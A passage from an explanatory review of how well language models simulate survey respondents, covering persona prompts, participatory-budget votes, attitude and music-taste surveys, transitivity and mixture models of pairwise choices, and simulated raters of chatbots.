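Researchers can still sample rankings, but these also collapse toward a single answer. If a model chose each position with the 97% certainty it had about O'Hare, 76% of its rankings of ten options would be identical (0.97 to the ninth power, since the first nine positions determine the last). Researchers can instead build rankings from conditional percentages, by asking for the favourite and then for the next choice among people with that favourite. But *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found that when a simulation fills in a respondent's answers one after another, the combinations depend on which question comes first. Starting from the favourite might therefore produce a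 different population than starting from the least liked option. Some of the basic shares in that study were also off by as much as 23.5 percentage points.

A model could instead state a summary of the rankings. The share of people who put each option first takes only ten numbers but leaves out the other nine positions. The share who prefer one option to the other, for each pair of options, takes 45 numbers, which may contradict each other. For example, no population could have 70% who prefer the library to the pool, 70% the pool to the skate park and 70% the skate park to the library. Each person's ranking can satisfy at most two of these preferences, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200%.

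Asking for one score per option, as in the sushi experiment, avoids such contradictions. The rankings don't collapse either, because a program draws them. A single list of scores doesn't separate groups with different preferences, but a language model could in principle state several lists, each with a share of the population, for a mixture model. It could also set the scale, which a single list lacks, by stating the percentage of people who prefer the top option to the bottom one.

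Stated distributions are flatter than real ones, which is a reason for caution about the scale of the utilities. If 90% of people prefer the top option but the model's stated figure is 80%, the difference in utility shrinks from 2.2 to 1.4, and the simulated rankings vary more than the real ones.

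## Attitude surveys and city votes under persona prompts

A stated distribution contains no individual respondents, but a researcher needs separate, varied respondents to compare young and old voters or to follow the same person through a whole questionnaire. Persona prompts are meant to restore the differences between respondents that repeated sampling from a single prompt loses.

### From survey record to persona

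A researcher usually turns the coded traits in one respondent's survey record into words and places them before the question, as Argyle and colleagues did with their backstories. She holds back the answers she wants to simulate so that she can compare them with the model's. *Answering the persona, not the person*, from November 2026, uses 31 traits. Its sample persona is a 47-year-old Polish woman who lives in a small town, has a paid job and is coping on her income. The prompt also lists 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature, with a rating of how well each describes her. It ends with a single attitude question and an instruction to give only the chosen answer.

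How the prompt presents these facts can change the answer. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (July 2026) reported in *When Synthetic Users Fail* that rewriting a list of traits as a sentence changed about 9% of the answers from two of Anthropic's Claude models, while repeating the prompt changed only 1% to 3%.

Even a well-written persona can supply only part of a population's variety. Statisticians split the variance of answers into two parts:

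total variance = variance between the average answers of different profiles + average variance within profiles.

The descriptions can create the first part. The second part requires the model to vary its answers among people who share a profile, and it disappears if the model always gives the profile's typical answer. For example, two Polish women of the same age with similar values often answer differently.

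### Ballots for city projects

An early test used participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. In *LLM Voting*, Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024) started from an experiment in which 180 university students in Zurich voted on 24 projects with a budget of 60,000 Swiss francs. The researchers gave the same ballots to GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2, both from 2023. There were four ballot formats: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking the top five, with five points for first place down to one for fifth.

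People ranked the projects in much the same collective order whichever ballot format they used, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 between formats. The average was 0.71 for GPT-4 and only 0.45 for LLaMA-2. Ranked ballots agreed best with the other formats for people, but worst for LLaMA-2. When the researchers reversed the order of the project list, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a tau of −0.2 with its old one.

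Yang and colleagues used the format with exactly five approvals for their main comparisons. Each persona described a student's district, favourite type of project (nature, culture or transport), and how much district, type and cost mattered to the student. The overlap in the table is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one.

| Simulated voters | Tau with the students' collective order | Average overlap with the matching student |
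|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no persona | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4, persona | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2, no persona | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2, persona | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Two random ballots would overlap by 0.13 on average, so LLaMA-2 without personas was barely better than chance. Personas raised GPT-4's number of shared projects from about one and a half out of five to a little over two. This is a real gain, but these personas stated the voter's interest in the types of project on the ballot, which gave them an advantage over the sushi personas, which used age, sex and region.

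The students gave about half of their votes to projects that matched their own district or favourite type, while GPT-4, given personas with those interests, gave such projects a larger share. Yang and colleagues suggest that people also vote for projects that benefit others. Without personas, GPT-4 strongly preferred transport projects, especially cycling, perhaps because the prompt said that every voter was a student.

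Raising the temperature made the ballots more varied but the collective order only slightly less similar to the students' order. Between temperatures 1 and 1.5, the average difference between two GPT-4 ballots (1 minus their overlap) rose from 0.44 to 0.67, while tau with the students' order fell from 0.39 to 0.37. Random variation largely cancels out when a program adds up 180 ballots. But these voters had no personas, so the added variety could not reflect which student preferred which project.

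Later simulated votes also matched group results better than individual ballots. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 voting personas for US presidential elections and for a participatory budget in the Swiss city of Aarau. They measured the match between two ballots as the share of option pairs on which the ballots agree. Simulated choices matched the voter's own 84.5% of the time in the US elections, but only 28% of the time in a hypothetical Aarau vote and under 6% in the real one. The drop is partly due to the ballot format, since a random guess between two candidates is right half the time. The winning projects matched much better, at about 70% under two voting rules that give minorities a proportional share of the budget. Removing the voters' stated project preferences from the personas lowered the match the most. A conventional neural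 network trained on the same traits predicted both individual ballots and collective results slightly better than the language models did.

### Too little variety among similar people

Attitude surveys allow a larger test because they record many traits and many answers for each person. *Answering the persona, not the person* drew 500 respondents from each of the 28 countries in the European Social Survey, 14,000 in all. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 15 questions for each respondent, on subjects such as trust, immigration, climate and religion. The study used regressions to measure how much of the variation in the answers the 31 traits predict. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the total variance of people's answers is 1.

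| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the traits explain | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance that the traits leave unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

Most of the variation among people is between individuals with similar recorded traits, and the models failed to reproduce between two thirds and four fifths of that variation. Repeating the questions recovers little of it. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variance between its repeated answers was only 12% of the unexplained variance among people.

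People's inconsistent answering can't plausibly explain the whole gap in predictability between them and GPT-5-mini, because this noise would have to make up more than three quarters of the variance in a typical human answer. The loss of variation also differs between questions. On political interest, 80% of Gemini's answers and 89% of GPT-5-mini's were "quite interested", compared with 33% of people's. A fifth of people said they were not interested at all, but only about one in a thousand synthetic respondents did. But on six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's, mostly because it answered very differently for different personas.

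The effective dimensions measure how closely the answers to different questions go together. Fifteen unrelated answers would have 15 dimensions, and 15 answers that always moved together would have one. The measure reduces to

dimensions = 15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation between two answers).

The figures in the table therefore correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models. Simulated respondents asked to rank ten policies would produce too few combinations of preferences. If they put one green policy near the top, they would put the others there too more reliably than real voters do.

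The likely reason is that the models reuse a few traits close in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for caring about nature accounted for 62% of the variation that the traits explained in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% in people's, for whom country mattered more. On income differences, the rating for equal treatment accounted for 67% in the model's answers and 14% in people's. Removing the three most influential traits for each question roughly halved the variance that the personas explained, but it didn't make the simulated respondents more individual, because GPT-5-mini relied on other traits instead. On life satisfaction, where the removed traits included income and health, its answers became nearly uniform.

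### Does the persona predict the person?

Although the persona strongly determines the synthetic answer, that answer only weakly predicts what the matching person said. In the European data, the correlation between the two was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. A regression trained on other people's answers reached 0.44 with the same 31 traits, so the models weighted the information in those traits poorly.

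In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the persona by giving two small open models the same prompt with and without eight traits such as age, religion and income. They used 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and about 2,350 respondents. LLaMA-2 matched people's exact answers 37.0% of the time without the persona and 36.6% with it. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B matched them 39.1% of the time without the persona and 39.8% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Random guessing would have matched 27.3% of answers.

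Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas shift errors from one subgroup to another, but the evidence that they harm particular groups is weak. LLaMA-2's accuracy, for example, rose from 34.7% to 36.6% for people with low incomes and fell from 37.9% to 36.7% for those with medium incomes. Only six of the 184 subgroup comparisons were significant even at the 10% level, fewer than the 18 or so expected by chance, and two of the six concerned a group of four farm owners. It is safer to conclude that the eight demographic traits made little difference to these two models.

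Larger models have not removed the problem. Chen and colleagues tested two Claude models and two Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Their baseline was a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographic traits, built from respondents outside the test. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best model tied with it. On the international questions, the table scored 38.8%, and the models scored between 17% and 25% when they gave a single answer. Where a survey already covers the question, then, the language model adds nothing to predicting individuals' answers, though a researcher may not have the human data the table needs.

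### Too much difference between groups

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers a single trait explains. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and up to 67% in the models' answers.

To show how this would affect a decision, the researchers calculated the share of each demographic segment that answered at the high end of the scale, then compared the highest segment with the lowest. The median gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 2.3 times the human gap on the American questions and 2.5 times on the international ones. Across models, the median ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times the human gap. Sonnet also picked the wrong segment as the most extreme in 50% of American and 72% of international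 comparisons. In 28% of international comparisons, it showed a gap of at least 25 points where people differed by 10 points or less.

These gaps partly reflect sample size. The human figures come from the full surveys, but the models answered for only about 100 respondents per question, or about 14 in each of the seven political groups. If half of the simulated respondents gave the high answer regardless of their politics, the gap between the highest and lowest group would still average about 36 points by chance. Picking the wrong segment may also matter little when several real segments are nearly tied. The strongest examples hold despite both problems. Dividing 100 people into seven groups at random would explain about 6% of the variation in their answers, far below 67%. And on whether the government should provide for everyone, real people's answers differed by less than five points across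 education levels, while those of Sonnet's personas differed by 74.

In the European study, much of the exaggeration must have come from differences between personas that real people with the same traits don't show. A regression predicted how people's answers should differ according to their traits. For each point of predicted difference, Gemini's answers differed by an average of 1.15 points and GPT-5-mini's by 0.91, so on average the models reproduced the real differences at about the right size.

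### One habit, two distortions

A model that gives the typical answer for each profile can exaggerate the difference between groups or erase it. Suppose a town has equal numbers of younger and older residents, and everyone ranks the library first, the pool second and the skate park third, or the reverse. Suppose also that the model gives every resident the most common ranking in their age group.

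| | Younger residents with the library first | Older residents with the library first | Whole town | Wasserstein distance for the whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A, real | 40% | 60% | 50% | – |
| Town A, synthetic | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Town B, real | 60% | 80% | 70% | – |
| Town B, synthetic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |

In town A, the synthetic survey widens the gap between the age groups from 20 points to 100 but matches the overall mix of rankings exactly. A check on the whole population would show no error, but a council that read the results by age would conclude that young and old want opposite things. In town B, the real gap is also 20 points, but the synthetic gap is zero, and the 30% who want the skate park most are missing from the synthetic results. Actual models are less extreme, but the example shows why the same survey can exaggerate some groups and flatten others.

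Averaging many personas can't repair either town. A larger panel only estimates the wrong group figures more precisely.

### Musical taste

Cultural tastes are closer than political attitudes to the preferences measured in a product or food survey, so they are a useful check. In *Not-quite-human tastes*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the 9,249 respondents to a US survey that asked whether they like each of 17 kinds of music. GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 answered as personas with seven traits, including age, race, education and income.

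The bias partly agrees with the attitude studies. With other traits held constant, white respondents were 12 percentage points more likely than others to like bluegrass, but white personas were 50 points more likely. Women were 11 points more likely than men to like Broadway musicals, and female personas were 56 points more likely than male ones. Income was almost unrelated to liking classical music among people but clearly related among personas. Other differences shrank or reversed among the personas. Women liked country music slightly more than men did, but this difference nearly disappeared. White respondents were 7.5 points more likely than others to like pop, while white personas were about 17 points less likely. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models learned what people write about music, including stereotypes about who listens to what, rather than how tastes combine in a representative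 sample.

The combinations of tastes differ from the European results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average strength of association between two genres was almost the same for personas (0.25) as for people (0.26). But the personas' strong links were between the wrong genres, and the two sets of associations correlated at only 0.06 across the 136 pairs. The association between hip-hop and bluegrass was 0.07 among people and 0.61 among personas. This measure doesn't show direction, so the link may well mean that personas who like one genre usually dislike the other. That would fit the race differences, since white personas were far more likely to like bluegrass and far less likely to like hip-hop.

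The personas also liked more genres than people did, between 40% and 46% on average compared with 24%. The gap varied widely by genre, so it could change the ranking, whereas an equal increase for every genre would not. Among GPT-4's personas, 82% liked folk music, compared with 19% of people, while 7% liked reggae, compared with 16% of people.

### What the aggregates can still show

Despite these errors, the personas ranked the genres by popularity fairly well. Based on the percentages in Ma and colleagues' results, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 each put 27 of the 136 pairs of genres in the wrong order and Claude put 21, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.60 to 0.69. All three models ranked classic rock first, as people did. But GPT-4 ranked folk third instead of eleventh, an error that could lead to a bad decision about a festival programme.

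Aggregate results can be accurate even when individual predictions are wrong, because many errors cancel. If a model misjudges individuals in both directions, or exaggerates the views of two groups that lean opposite ways, the total may still be about right. *Answering the persona, not the person* defends synthetic respondents on these grounds. It recommends them for quick exploration, testing question wording and comparing broad segments of the population, but not for replacing individuals or studying differences within a segment. The same distinction applies to the persona-based chatbot raters discussed later.

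Chen and colleagues also found good aggregate results, especially when they asked for percentages instead of a single answer for each profile. On the American questions, the pooled distributions had a Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human ones of 0.01 to 0.02 with percentages, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers. Asking for percentages didn't reliably reduce the influence of demographic traits, though, and the smallest model returned unusable output for 85% of the international prompts.

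The defence is stronger for the order of options than for exact levels. In the European study, the two models' average answers were off by 0.44 and 0.50 of a standard deviation. They erred in the same direction on 12 of the 15 questions, so averaging them would not have cancelled the error. Both overstated people's interest in politics and their willingness to take responsibility for the climate. The recommendation to compare broad segments is the hardest to accept, since Chen and colleagues found some of the largest errors in such comparisons. A synthetic panel might suggest which segments are worth comparing, but real answers are needed to establish the size of the difference and sometimes its direction.

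## Moral dilemmas and jokes as pairwise choices

Researchers who combine synthetic choices into one average ranking assume that the choices fit a single ranking, apart from some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. Half of the prompts gave the models a role, such as professional comedian, but none asked them to imitate a survey respondent or predict what people would choose. The results therefore bear on how to fit statistical models to synthetic choices, and only indirectly on whether those choices resemble people's.

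### Choosing between every pair

Each model compared every pair of items within four sets of 50, or 1,225 pairs per set. In one set, it picked the funnier of two jokes. Another set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid hitting someone. The items were types of pedestrian, some with a crossing signal, and the model picked which one to sacrifice. In the third set it picked the US city with more people, and in the fourth the isotope with the longer half-life. The questions in these last two sets have correct answers, so inconsistent choices there can't come from conflicting values.

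Models often favour an option because of its position, its label or the wording of the question. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings, showed each pair equally often in both orders, and labelled the items with random letters. They collected several replies in each condition and pooled them into one share per pair. They also ran their main test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

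The control for labels is weaker. According to the published procedure, the program drew two letters for each pair and kept them for all of that pair's prompts. If a model prefers D to Q, the item labelled D has an advantage in every comparison of that pair. This bias averages out over many pairs but not within one, so it could make choices inconsistent even when wording and order stay fixed. Drawing new letters for every reply would remove the problem.

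### The athlete, the executive and the old woman

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman. These choices form a cycle, so they don't fit any consistent ranking.

A cycle is an extreme violation of a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, the condition requires

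P(i beats k) ≥ the larger of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k).

In the moral dilemmas, the person chosen for sacrifice counts as the winner. If the athlete beats the executive 70% of the time and the executive beats the old woman 60% of the time, the athlete must beat the old woman at least 70% of the time. A share of 65% would fall short by five points, although the majority choices would still fit a single ranking of the three.

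Any model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution meets the condition, whatever the shape of that distribution. In such a model, the chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores and never falls as the gap grows. The gap between the athlete and the old woman is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the whole class of models that meet the condition, which includes the Bradley-Terry model and the similar Thurstone model, whose noise is normally distributed.

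Strong transitivity is guaranteed only if the noise has the same distribution for every item. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with normal noise whose standard deviation is 0.5 for A and B but 3 for C. A then beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. Strong transitivity would require at least 92%, so it fails even though each item has a single average score. The model that Mao and colleagues fitted to the sushi data allows the noise to vary between items in this way. So does the model in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which describes language models' preferences over 500 possible states of the world. A failure of strong transitivity therefore doesn't rule out either model, but a genuine cycle does, because in both models the item with the higher average score wins more than half the time.

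### Measuring the violations

Chawla and colleagues sorted the items by their average share of wins and averaged the shortfall over all triplets i, j, k in that order:

D = average of max(larger of P(i beats j) and P(j beats k) − P(i beats k), 0).

Some shortfalls appear by chance even if a single score list is correct. To estimate how many, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the result of each pair from the difference in average wins and never falls as that difference grows. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from the curve and compared D in the real and simulated data. This method assumes no particular shape of noise, but it uses average wins in place of scores, which works well only if the scores are fairly close together.

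The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones at the 5% level for all 28 combinations of model and item set, in each of the eight conditions, so neither sampling error nor the pooling of wordings and orders can fully explain it. But some violations were tiny. For Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the real shortfall typically exceeded the simulated ones by 0.02 percentage points. On the moral dilemmas, the typical excess ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 points.

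Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triplets for the largest models they tested. The two results are compatible, because a triplet can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. Their options were also more varied, from owning a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and large differences in preference make cycles rare.

### Several rankings in one model

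Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices combine several rankings, each internally consistent. Combining even two opposite rankings can create a cycle. Suppose a model uses one ranking for 60% of its choices, with Bradley-Terry worths of 9 for the old woman, 3 for the executive and 1 for the athlete. It uses the reverse ranking for the other 40%, with worths of 1 for the old woman, 19 for the executive and 361 for the athlete.

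| Chosen for sacrifice | Ranking used 60% of the time | Ranking used 40% of the time | All choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete over executive | 25% | 95% | 53% |
| Executive over old woman | 25% | 95% | 53% |
| Old woman over athlete | 90% | 0.3% | 54% |

The less common ranking determines the first two comparisons because it makes one choice nearly certain in each, while the more common ranking makes the opposite choice only moderately likely. In the third comparison, both rankings make their choices nearly certain, so the more common ranking determines the result.

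To look for such rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, called components, and gave each one a share of random choices:

P(i beats j) = sum over components of weight × [r/2 + (1 − r) × worth of i / (worth of i + worth of j)].

Here r is the share of the component's choices that are random. Language models sometimes state that they are picking at random, especially in difficult dilemmas, and r accounts for these choices. With r = 0.2, an item that would otherwise win 99% of the time wins 89%. Without r, the program would have to shrink the gaps between scores to fit the extra losses, which would also change its predictions for closer pairs. Random choices can't create cycles, because they move every probability towards 50% without changing their order.

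The program also estimates the number of components. The first takes a random share of the total weight, the second takes a random share of what remains, and so on, up to five. This prior, a truncated Dirichlet process, favours a small number of components unless the data support more. The researchers then summarise the weights as an effective number of components:

effective number = exp(−sum of weight × ln(weight)).

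The formula gives 1 when one component has all the weight and 5 when five components have equal weight. For human votes from the Moral Machine, which split into components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, it gives about 2.6. The table shows the results for the two subjective sets. The excess violation is the median over the eight conditions, in percentage points, and an asterisk marks fits in which the estimation did not converge properly.

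| | Moral dilemmas: excess violation | Moral dilemmas: components | Jokes: excess violation | Jokes: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.89 | 2.4 | 1.64* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.86 | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.85 | 1.7 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.81* | 3.8 | 1.88 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.43 | 5.8 | 3.49* |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.93 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 3.12 |
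| Human votes | – | 2.57 | – | – |

The highest counts are the least reliable. DeepSeek's 4.89 is close to the maximum of five, so the limit may have determined it. In tests on simulated data, the program recovered one, two or three components well but was less accurate with five, and it failed when random choices dominated. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that, given unlimited data, isolated pairwise choices among at least five items almost always determine a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models, but their proof does not cover larger mixtures.

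The number of components doesn't track the size of the violations either. GPT-OSS had the second-highest number of components on the moral dilemmas but the smallest excess violation. In eight of the 28 combinations, including Gemma 4 on the moral dilemmas, the mixture used only one component even though the transitivity test found significant violations. Something else must explain those violations, such as label effects or noise that differs between items.

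### Predicting pairs the program has not seen

A model with five score lists can fit noise more easily than one with a single list, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They hid all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted each statistical model to the rest and predicted the hidden shares, repeating this until they had hidden every pair once. In most cases, the mixture predicted at least as well as both a standard Bradley-Terry model and one with random choices added. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

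These gains are the best evidence for the mixture. Random label effects can't easily explain them, because the letters assigned to a hidden pair are independent of those assigned to other pairs. But the comparison leaves out a single score list with separate spreads, the kind of model that fitted the sushi data much better than Plackett-Luce. The mixture's advantage might be smaller against that model.

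The mixture had little or no advantage on jokes and city populations. The paper attributes this to choices that nearly fit one ranking. Yet it reports more than one component on jokes for five of the seven models, and the extra components are of little use if they don't improve predictions.

The factual questions also show that a component doesn't necessarily represent a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two components with a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in the largest component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but interpret the components in the moral dilemmas as competing values. The statistical method can't distinguish confusion from competing values, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent evidence of what the components mean.

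### Other explanations for cycles

A consistent rule can produce cyclic preferences if it uses several attributes. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) tested this with gambles in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. One set included a 7/24 chance of $5.00, a 9/24 chance of $4.50 and an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone might take the larger prize when the chances are close and the better chance when they are far apart. If a gap of 2/24 counts as close and 4/24 as far apart, that person prefers the first gamble to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first. The psychologist Amos Tversky documented this pattern in people. Across 20 language models, Song and colleagues found 222 cycles in this direction and 108 in the opposite one. Cycles made up only 5.5% of all triplets, and one model, Qwen 3 30B, produced nearly a quarter of the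 222.

The moral choices could arise in a similar way. A model might save the athlete rather than the old woman because he is fit, the old woman rather than the executive because she is frail, and the executive rather than the athlete because of his position. That would reproduce GPT-OSS's cycle without switching between rankings. Chawla and colleagues mention this kind of explanation and correlated noise between similar items, but their mixture doesn't distinguish either from multiple rankings.

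*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the mixture. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which of two moral violations was worse. Each set of questions covered seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and physical care. The five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders produced 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, which avoids sampling error.

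They tested separately whether the choices fit a single ranking and whether they fit a mixture of rankings. A single ranking only has to agree with the majority choice in every pair. A mixture doesn't have to, but the shares for x over y, y over z and z over x can't add up to more than 200%. For example, if each of those shares is 60%, a mixture can fit but a single ranking can't. If they are 100%, 100% and 50%, a single ranking fits because the 50% share is a tie, but no mixture does.

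Of the 60 sets, 36 fit a single ranking and only 13 fit any mixture. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, the human study whose design Wasson and colleagues followed, found that the choices of all 28 participants were consistent with both. But that study had to allow for sampling error, while the test on language models counts even tiny violations. For example, shares of 99%, 99% and 97% describe a very clear ranking but fail the mixture test by one point.

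Pooling is a bigger problem for the mixture of Bradley-Terry models. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's choices over all severities and both orders, the averaged choices of four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini's averaged choices fit a mixture although none of its 12 separate sets did. Averaging can create such a fit, but it can't remove one that all the sets share, because an average of mixtures is itself a mixture. Chawla and colleagues fitted their components to choices pooled over wordings and orders, so some components may reflect reactions to particular prompts. Fitting the mixture separately for each combination of wording and order would show whether the same components reappear.

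### Testing before ranking

Before fitting one ranking to synthetic choices, a researcher should test whether one ranking can describe them. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, divide preferences into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part, then test whether the cyclic part is zero. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds around a loop of comparisons add up to zero, but in the example with 53%, 53% and 54% they add up to about 0.4. Singh and Davidov prove that their tests can't detect a misfit if the comparisons contain no loops, so a survey that compares every policy only with the status quo would always appear consistent.

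The researcher should run the test within one wording and order before pooling, and also check predictions on held-out pairs. A model that guesses on every pair has shares of 50%, which a mixture fits perfectly, so passing the test is not enough. Song and colleagues found that raising the temperature improved the mixture fit, probably for this reason. If a single ranking does not fit the shares, a mixture or separate spreads may work. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a model that does not require a ranking. Reporting the share for each pair is also better than reporting a ranking that contradicts many of them.

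A mixture can fit a model's replies well without describing a population. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that variety in one model's repeated replies doesn't show that it reproduces the differences between people. In the human Moral Machine data, the largest component favors saving children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. The second largest, with 26% of the weight, roughly reverses that ranking and favors people of high status. Gemma 4's only ranking resembles the first, with a rank correlation of 0.68, so a survey based on its choices would leave out the second view. Gemma 3's 1.93 components are closer to the human number of 2.57, but they match neither view.

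## Simulated raters of chatbots

The jokes and moral dilemmas tested language models' own choices. AI developers more often want a model to choose between chatbot replies as people would, because they use such choices to train and test chatbots. In the usual form of training on human feedback, the chatbot learns from a reward model, which predicts people's choices, often with the Bradley-Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the choices without a reward model, making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Developers also have people rank finished chatbots.

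Human judgements are slow to collect. Professional annotators in He, Qi and colleagues' *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute to compare two replies. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons take almost 1,600 hours. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) offered early evidence that a language model's judgements could approximate human feedback. *PERSONA* (2024), a test environment for training chatbots on diverse preferences, represented individual people with written profiles. Researchers now often use such simulated people to evaluate methods that adapt a chatbot to each user. In May 2026, Kirk, Liu and colleagues' *PRISM-X* compared simulated raters with the people they were supposed to represent.

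### Four chatbots and 530 people

In 2023, the PRISM project collected ratings of chatbot replies from 1,500 people in 75 countries, along with their demographic details and a short statement of how each wanted a chatbot to behave. Kirk and colleagues used these ratings to fine-tune two chatbots. In September 2025, they brought back 530 participants, from 52 countries, to compare these chatbots with a standard one and with one whose prompt described the participant.

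| Chatbot | How it works | Worth from human rankings | Average first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, with a learned adjustment for each person | 0.31 | 355 characters |
| Pooled | Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, the same for all | 0.30 | 355 characters |
| Standard | Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without the PRISM ratings | 0.22 | 306 characters |
| Prompted | A standard Llama model with a description of the person in the prompt | 0.17 | 262 characters |

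Each participant completed four sessions, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing. In every session they typed an opening message, saw all four chatbots' replies side by side, and kept talking to them for at least two minutes. They then ranked the chatbots without knowing which was which.

OpenAI's GPT-4o later role-played each participant and ranked the chatbots. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, statement of preferences and description of their values. In the reading test, GPT-4o also received the four conversations the person had held. In the conversation test, it received only the session's topic, talked to the four chatbots itself and then ranked them. Outdated profiles are unlikely to explain much of its error, since 92% of participants agreed in 2025 that their 2023 statement still reflected their preferences.

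### A correlation based on four options

Kirk and colleagues fitted separate Plackett-Luce models to the human rankings and GPT-4o's simulated rankings from 1,855 sessions. The two sets of estimated worths correlated at 0.99 in the reading test, with a typical error of 0.010, and at 0.98 in the conversation test, with a typical error of 0.012. Giving all four chatbots equal worth would have produced an error of about 0.058, so the simulated rankings reflected real differences in popularity.

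The conversation test also reproduced the human order. The reading test swapped the personal and pooled chatbots, which is a small mistake because people preferred the personal one in only 51% of comparisons. But a developer might run such a test to learn whether adapting a chatbot to each user is worthwhile, and here the typical error was as large as the difference between the two chatbots. That difference was not statistically significant in the human rankings, although participants' ratings put the personal chatbot 1.5 points ahead on a scale from 0 to 100.

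A correlation of 0.99 is less impressive with four chatbots than it would be with forty. Swapping the human worths of the top two chatbots still gives a correlation of 0.99. A forecast that rated the two fine-tuned chatbots equally good and the other two equally bad would reach 0.95. Kirk and colleagues obtained the same figure in a further test, in which GPT-4o began its conversations with the participant's own opening message, although GPT-4o ranked the prompted chatbot above the standard one.

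The average length of each chatbot's first reply also correlates with the human worths at 0.99, and length probably contributed to the human ranking. Compared with the standard chatbot, the odds of first place were 1.7 times as high for the personal chatbot and 1.6 times as high for the pooled one, but controlling for length reduced both figures to 1.19. A simulated rater that favored long answers could therefore have recovered nearly the whole order without capturing any of the participants' other preferences. Chatbots with replies of similar length would provide a harder test.

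### Predicting one person's ranking

GPT-4o did much worse at predicting how a particular person ranked the chatbots in a particular session. The table includes two estimates based on the human worths.

| Source of the prediction | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order | Top choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Simulated and human rankings matched at random (estimate) | 0.04 | 52% | 26% |
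| GPT-4o, conversation test | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The average human order every time (estimate) | 0.18 | 59% | 31% |
| GPT-4o, reading test | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

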